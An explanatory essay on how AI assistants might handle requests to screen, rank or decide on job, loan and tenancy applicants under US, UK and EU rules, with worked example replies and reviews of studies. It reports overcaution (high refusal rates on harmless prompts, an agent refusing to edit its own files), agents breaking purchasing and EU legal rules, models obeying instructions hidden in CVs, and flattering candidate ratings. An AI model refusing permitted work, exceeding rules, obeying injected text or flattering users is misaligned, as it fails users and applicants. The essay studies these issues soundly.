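An assistant that answers and states the condition gives the user what she wanted and may tell her about a duty she didn't know she had. This works well if she can still meet the condition afterwards, as a British employer can by telling rejected applicants about an automated decision and letting them contest it. But if she had to meet the condition first, the warning comes too late. A New York manager who reads "you need a bias audit to use this" below a ranked list has already seen the ranking and can't easily forget who came top.

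Most managers who ask for the best five want to save time, and changing the task lets the assistant help with that while leaving the choice to them. It also requires less legal knowledge, since a decision generally falls outside Article 22 and several other rules if a person really judges each application. But the manager doesn't get what she asked for, and the assistant should be open about that. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, lists giving watered-down help without telling the user why among the mistakes to avoid.

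Refusing is the simplest policy, and there are reasons to choose it. The applicants can't object, the assistant can't check what the manager tells it, and if thousands of employers send similar requests to one model, the same people may be rejected everywhere. A provider can also measure refusals and cite them to support its claim that the assistant is not for hiring. But refusing doesn't help the applicants if the manager then switches to a less careful assistant or rejects thirty-five people on instinct.

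Refusal makes most sense for requests that would be unlawful even with an audit, notice or review, such as "leave out anyone close to retirement". Anthropic's default rules bar Claude from facilitating illegal discrimination against its users, even if the business deploying it tells it to. Applicants are usually not users, so they depend on Claude's more general judgement about harm to third parties.

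| Position | Rules it suits | Steps it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as asked | General law, if nothing suggests an unlawful criterion | Giving facts |
| Answer and state the condition | A duty triggered by use, such as the UK safeguards or an adverse action notice | Giving an assessment or recommending |
| Change the task | A prohibition such as Article 22, or a precondition such as New York's audit | Assessing or recommending, which the assistant replaces with giving facts |
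| Refuse | Discrimination law, if the user asks for an unlawful criterion | Deciding or carrying out a decision that nobody will review |

If the assistant can't tell which rule applies, changing the task is the best default for assessments and recommendations. A wrong guess then means the manager spends some time reading, whereas under the first two policies it may mean an applicant loses her chance of the job.

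### Redirections that still save time

A redirection has to do some of the work the manager wanted done, or she will experience it as a refusal.

The assistant can help the manager settle job-related criteria before it sees any CVs. For a café, these might be weekend availability, experience with a commercial coffee machine and a food safety certificate, each with a note of what counts as evidence. Fixing the criteria early makes it harder to adjust them later in favour of someone she likes. A New York employer that wants to use a ranking also needs them for its notice. She should choose them herself, because the European Commission's draft guidelines treat as high-risk a system that works out which qualifications a job requires. The assistant can word them clearly and question any that seem unrelated to the job, such as "young and energetic".

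The assistant can then extract the same facts for everyone without weighting them. It gives each applicant the same columns, quotes the words in the CV that support each entry, and writes "not stated" where a fact is missing. It keeps applicants in the order they applied and adds no totals or comments such as "strong". Quoting the CV is safer than marking each applicant yes or no, because even sorting CVs by keyword counts as simplified output under New York's rule.

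The assistant can also help by drafting one set of interview questions from the criteria, for the manager to ask every applicant. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) tested whether models keep such questions lawful. Each of 18 models chose 25 interview questions from a bank of 150 lawful and 50 unlawful ones under US federal law. When the prompt contained only job details, no model chose more than 6.6% unlawful questions on average. The unlawful questions that models most often chose sounded practical, such as "What are your childcare arrangements?" An assistant can replace that question with one about whether the applicant can work the advertised hours.

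The models did much worse when the prompt included a company policy that required managers to assess personal matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of unlawful questions rose from zero to 63.4%. Newer models were often less affected, though not always, and Claude Opus 4.7's results hardly changed. So an employer that pastes its interview policy into the conversation should still have someone check the questions.

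After the manager has decided, the assistant can look for inconsistencies in her notes. It might point out that she rejected applicant 8 for having no till experience but invited applicant 21, who has none either. She then rereads both applications and may change either result. The check is most useful before she sends any rejections. The assistant should only point out the inconsistency, because suggesting whom to invite would turn the check back into a recommendation. It also shouldn't rate the manager as a recruiter, because that would be profiling her.

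Finally, the assistant can explain which notice or audit the manager needs and draft the notice. This is sometimes the most valuable help, because a manager who knows that New York requires ten business days' notice can plan for it when filling the next vacancy.

### Whether summaries and warnings make a difference

One objection to these redirections is that a summary also steers the decision, as the rarely checked interview summaries described earlier could. If the summary leaves something out or is worded more warmly for one applicant than another, the manager may only nominally be making the judgement herself.

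Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, tested which parts of a CV summary change with the applicant's name. They had four models write almost a million summaries of fictional CVs, with eight versions of each CV that differed only in the name. Every summary had three factual sentences and a final sentence on how well the applicant fitted the job. The factual sentences stayed largely the same across names, while the final sentence sometimes changed in small but important ways. For one chief executive post, a model credited an applicant with "the ability to direct staff" under one name and with "staff management" under another.

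Two of the four models, Gemma and GPT-4o-mini, then scored the applicants from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini's scores for the same CV under different names differed by at least two points in 5.4% of cases when it read the CV itself, 5.9% when it read the complete summary, and 14.0% when it read only the summary's final sentence. But in the tenth of cases where the final sentence varied most in how much initiative it attributed to the applicant, such differences were about twice as common with the complete summary as with the CV. No group consistently did worse, so an ordinary bias audit would probably miss the problem.

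The scores came from models, not recruiters, and the four models that wrote the summaries are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to a manager using a current assistant. Still, the results support using a table of quoted facts rather than a prose summary. Most of the cases that were unstable when the name changed were also unstable when the same model summarised the same CV twice. As a quick check, a manager can therefore generate a second summary and read the CV closely if the two differ.

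A table doesn't fully remove the objection, because someone has to choose the columns. A column for "longest time in one job" draws attention to career breaks even if nobody gives it any weight. So it matters that the manager chooses columns based on criteria she can defend.

Another objection is that a disclaimer changes nothing. This is probably true of a generic one such as "AI can make mistakes, so please use your own judgement." People in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues followed biased recommendations even when they had a low opinion of the recommendations, and a standard sentence under every answer is easy to ignore. Such a disclaimer doesn't change the legal position either, since courts and regulators look at how people use a score.

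There is better evidence for specific instructions. In *HireWatch*, Nghiem and colleagues also gave the interview task to HR professionals. Among those given the company policy, 11.6% of the questions they chose were unlawful. The share was 1.9% in a group that also received an instruction to comply that named the relevant laws. The same instruction helped the models a great deal, and adding the full legal text made little further difference. However, the participants read the instruction before they chose, whereas a disclaimer usually follows the answer. To influence the manager, an assistant should therefore name the rule and what it requires of her before producing anything she could act on.

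### A café in New York and a recruiter in Berlin

The following replies are illustrations of how an assistant could apply these ideas.

A café owner in New York City pastes in twelve CVs and asks which three people she should interview. She writes "my café" and the CVs are from strangers, so she is almost certainly hiring. Local Law 144 applies if the assistant's list will be the main basis for her choice. A good reply would be: "New York City requires a bias audit and advance notice if you rely mainly on an AI ranking to choose applicants. I can instead put everyone's availability, experience and certificates in a table so you can compare them quickly. What does the job require?"

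The assistant doesn't know whether the café is in the city or elsewhere in the state, or how much weight she would have given the list. If she had planned to read all twelve CVs and use the list as a minor factor, the ranking would have been lawful and redirecting her would have been slightly overcautious. She loses little, because reading twelve CVs takes half an hour. She may also be exempt from some of the federal discrimination statutes, which generally apply only to employers with at least 15 employees, but the assistant should leave out unlawful criteria anyway.

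A recruiter in Berlin with 400 applications asks an assistant for the best 30 and says she will reject the rest. The number of CVs and her stated plan show that no person will consider the other 370 applicants, so Article 22 of the GDPR applies. She may never have heard of this article, whose predecessor was little used in practice, according to the legal study *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

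Reading everything would take her almost 17 hours, so the assistant has to offer something faster. It could reply, "Rejecting 370 people on my ranking alone would probably break the GDPR unless an exception applies. If you tell me which requirements are essential, I can show you where each CV mentions them, so you can decide on each application much faster." If this lets her judge each application in one minute, she will need under seven hours.

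It is unclear whether one minute is enough for a meaningful review. That probably depends on whether she opens the CV when the table leaves her in doubt. The employer might also have an exception that she didn't mention, such as valid explicit consent. From December 2027, it will also be uncertain whether the EU AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks applies. A table of quotations has a good claim to the exemption, but not if the same assistant later sorts it by suitability.

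### A loan in Ohio and a flat in Chicago

A loan officer in Ohio pastes in an application and types "approve or deny?" The request concerns only one applicant, but the officer has power over her and wants a verdict. American lending law doesn't forbid the question, but a lender that refuses the loan must give the reasons it actually used, and the assistant's opinion would be an unvalidated judgement.

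Comparing the application with the lender's own policy is more useful than giving a verdict. In an example from *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of anti-Muslim bias in language models, a fictional lender approves applicants with a credit score of at least 700, debt payments of at most 36% of income and two years of stable employment. The applicant has a score of 688, debt payments at 39% of income and two and a half years in her job after an earlier gap. The policy sends an application to review if one criterion is marginal and declines it if two are clearly unmet. This applicant narrowly misses two, so the policy doesn't settle her case, and a one-word answer would leave that out.

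The assistant could reply, "Her credit score is 12 points below your minimum, and her debt ratio is 3 percentage points above your limit. Your policy doesn't cover applicants who narrowly miss both. I suggest writing down your reasons before you decide, because a refusal notice has to give the real ones." The assistant still can't determine whether the policy is lawful, whether the officer has left out something that matters, such as a second income, or whether the officer is allowed to put customers' data into this account.

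A landlord in Chicago describes two families to an AI assistant and asks which would make better tenants. Her wording ("my flat") and the choice between named applicants strongly suggest that she is making a real decision. She hasn't mentioned race or children as a reason, but her description includes both families' names and their children's ages. The Fair Housing Act applies to her decision whether or not she uses AI.

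The order effect that Roy and colleagues found in comparisons of CVs may also apply to comparisons of tenants. If so, the landlord might get a different family by pasting in their details in the opposite order, without knowing it. A reasonable reply would be: "I won't pick a family, but I can check both against the same criteria, such as income, references and moving date. I'll ignore the children and anything that suggests ethnicity or religion. Which criteria do you use for every applicant?"

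If both families meet the criteria, she could offer the flat to whichever applied first, as long as she announced this rule in advance. If she gets a comparison from another assistant, she can at least test it. Fair housing enforcers have traditionally sent pairs of testers with similar backgrounds and needs who differ in a protected characteristic, as *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) explains. The landlord can do something similar by asking again with the names and the details about children swapped, and then with the families in the opposite order.

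The remaining uncertainties are mostly about the flat and the landlord. A legal occupancy limit could make family size relevant. If the landlord lives in the building, she may be largely exempt from the federal Act, although state or city law could still apply. If one family has a housing voucher, "income" needs a careful definition.

### An applicant who asks about her own chances

The fifth request looks similar but needs a different response. Someone pastes in a job advertisement and "my CV", then asks for a score out of 10 and her chances of an interview. She isn't making a decision about anyone else, and none of the rules on automated decisions restrict this help. The assistant should answer as asked: "I'd give it 7. You meet four of the five requirements, but your CV doesn't mention budgeting, so an example would help if you have one. I can't estimate your chances reliably without knowing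 who else has applied."

A refusal would hurt one of the people these laws protect. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid forms of overcaution such as refusing a reasonable request because of unlikely harms, or misjudging a request by its superficial features. The user could be an employer who has changed "her" to "my", but an employer gains little from one score with advice on improving the CV.

Flattery is the greater risk here. In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), nine models acted as an HR manager and assessed completed hiring questionnaires. None rated any candidate "Not Recommended", and GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat gave every candidate the same strong recommendation. An applicant therefore learns more by asking which requirements her application doesn't show she meets than by asking for a score. The assistant can't know whether the employer will screen her CV with AI, but it can tell her that she may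 have a right to ask.

### An agent told to reject everyone below 70

In the last case, an employer has connected an assistant to its recruitment mailbox and told it to score every new application and send a rejection to everyone who scores below 70. Of the 212 applications, 131 score below 70.

Here the assistant carries out the decision itself. When it only ranks applicants in a chat, it has to guess whether the manager will read the CVs, and it has no influence after the chat ends. An agent that sends the rejections can tell that nobody has reviewed them unless it has been told that someone has. It also controls the last step, so it can wait. A day's delay does the employer very little harm, but by the time the employer apologizes for a mistaken rejection, the applicant may have accepted another job.

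The agent can therefore require approval before it sends any rejections. It could reply, "I've drafted 131 rejections but haven't sent any. Could you open each application and confirm or change the result? I'll send only the rejections you confirm. Where are the job and the company based?"

The approval step can't be a single button for all 131, because that would produce the nine-second review described earlier. The software could show the CV before the score and record who confirmed each result. It doesn't need to ask before booking an interview room, though. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, but it also considers it a fault to check in more than necessary on simple tasks.

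Written instructions alone are a weak safeguard. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, gave twelve models the job of buying a company's supplies. Their instructions included an environmental rule for large purchases, but suppliers that met it cost nearly twice as much as the others. The rule was not enough to make the agents comply. Stating the penalty could reduce compliance, because an agent could then weigh the fine against the savings.

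*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems when agents working for organisations in the EU, including some that screened job applicants, were given ordinary requests. The seven models acted lawfully in only 38% to 55% of runs, and adding the text of the law made a negligible difference to the best of them. These results probably overstate the problem for current agents, because the models date from 2025 and the scoring ignored some legal justifications. The published instructions also told the agent to act at once without asking permission.

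The employer's software should therefore block sending until an authorised person approves. Roy and colleagues tested requests to override a screening decision and found that separating permissions from the text people write reduced the models' compliance with unauthorised employees from about 65% to 1%. Compliance with instructions that applicants had hidden in their CVs fell from about 96% to below 6%. Even 6% is too high for an agent that can reject people, which is another reason to have a person look at the CV.

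In the UK, the employer may automate these rejections if it provides the safeguards and uses no sensitive data, so the law doesn't require a person to approve each one. The provider's terms may still require it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), for example, prohibit automating high-stakes actions in employment, housing and credit without human review. In Berlin, a person's approval could take the rejections outside Article 22, but only if that person really considers each application. The agent can record that she opened the file but can't tell whether she considered the application.

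### What assistants do at present

No published study appears to have directly tested whether general assistants help, redirect or decline when a request falls under these rules. Researchers have collected many judgments that language models made about applicants, but they usually designed their experiments to get an answer.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models to decide in exactly one word whether to call applicants, and excluded any response that contained neither "yes" nor "no". For its mortgage decisions, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* blocked every output except the letters for approval and denial, so the model could not have refused. *HireWatch* counts a refusal as a response with no unlawful questions, so a model that refuses everything looks perfectly compliant. These studies show that many models will judge applicants when a developer instructs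 them to, but not how models respond when someone like a café owner asks in a chat window.

The evidence on over-refusal is also indirect. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections. It found that current models rarely fail the older collections for detecting needless refusals, but good results on standard tests don't always carry over to a specialised field. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused a set of harmless biology research prompts in about 92% of its responses. Mistral Large 3 refused under 1% of all the prompts in the same test, including the borderline ones.

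Agents can also be overcautious. *1GC-7RC* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook its own working files for suspicious outside code and refused to edit them. Nobody knows whether refusals of requests about CVs and tenancies are rare, as in the standard tests, or more common, as in biology. The answer could also change quickly, because providers have several reasons to become more cautious about hiring requests, including the EU's draft guidelines.

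### A test that would settle it

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) recommends measuring how far AI systems comply with the law in different fields and jurisdictions. For automated decisions, researchers could write requests about jobs, loans and tenancies in four places with different rules, covering all five steps from giving facts to carrying out a decision. That makes 60 situations, or 240 requests if each has four wordings. They would add 240 look-alikes, such as requests from applicants about their own CVs and from teachers with invented cases. Sending each request ten times, in a separate conversation each time, would produce 4,800 responses per model.

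Lawyers who didn't know which model had written a response would record whether it answered, stated a condition, changed the task or refused, and whether it described any law correctly. Refusing an acceptable request because it resembles an unacceptable one would count as an error, and so would ranking applicants in New York without mentioning the audit. The CVs would have to vary naturally so that the models don't detect the test. The researchers should also test the assistants in their ordinary apps, because a provider may give an assistant different instructions there than in the version developers use.

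This would show what assistants do but not which policy is best for applicants. To compare the policies, researchers could give 400 managers the same forty CVs and randomly assign each manager to an assistant that follows one of the four policies. They would record how many CVs each manager opened, how long she took, whether she chose the candidates known to be stronger, and whether she took the task to another assistant. If managers who received a table read more CVs and chose equally well, the case for changing the task would be strong. If half of them pasted the CVs into a different chatbot and asked for the best five, changing the task would protect applicants much less than it appears to, and stating the condition clearly before answering might do more good.
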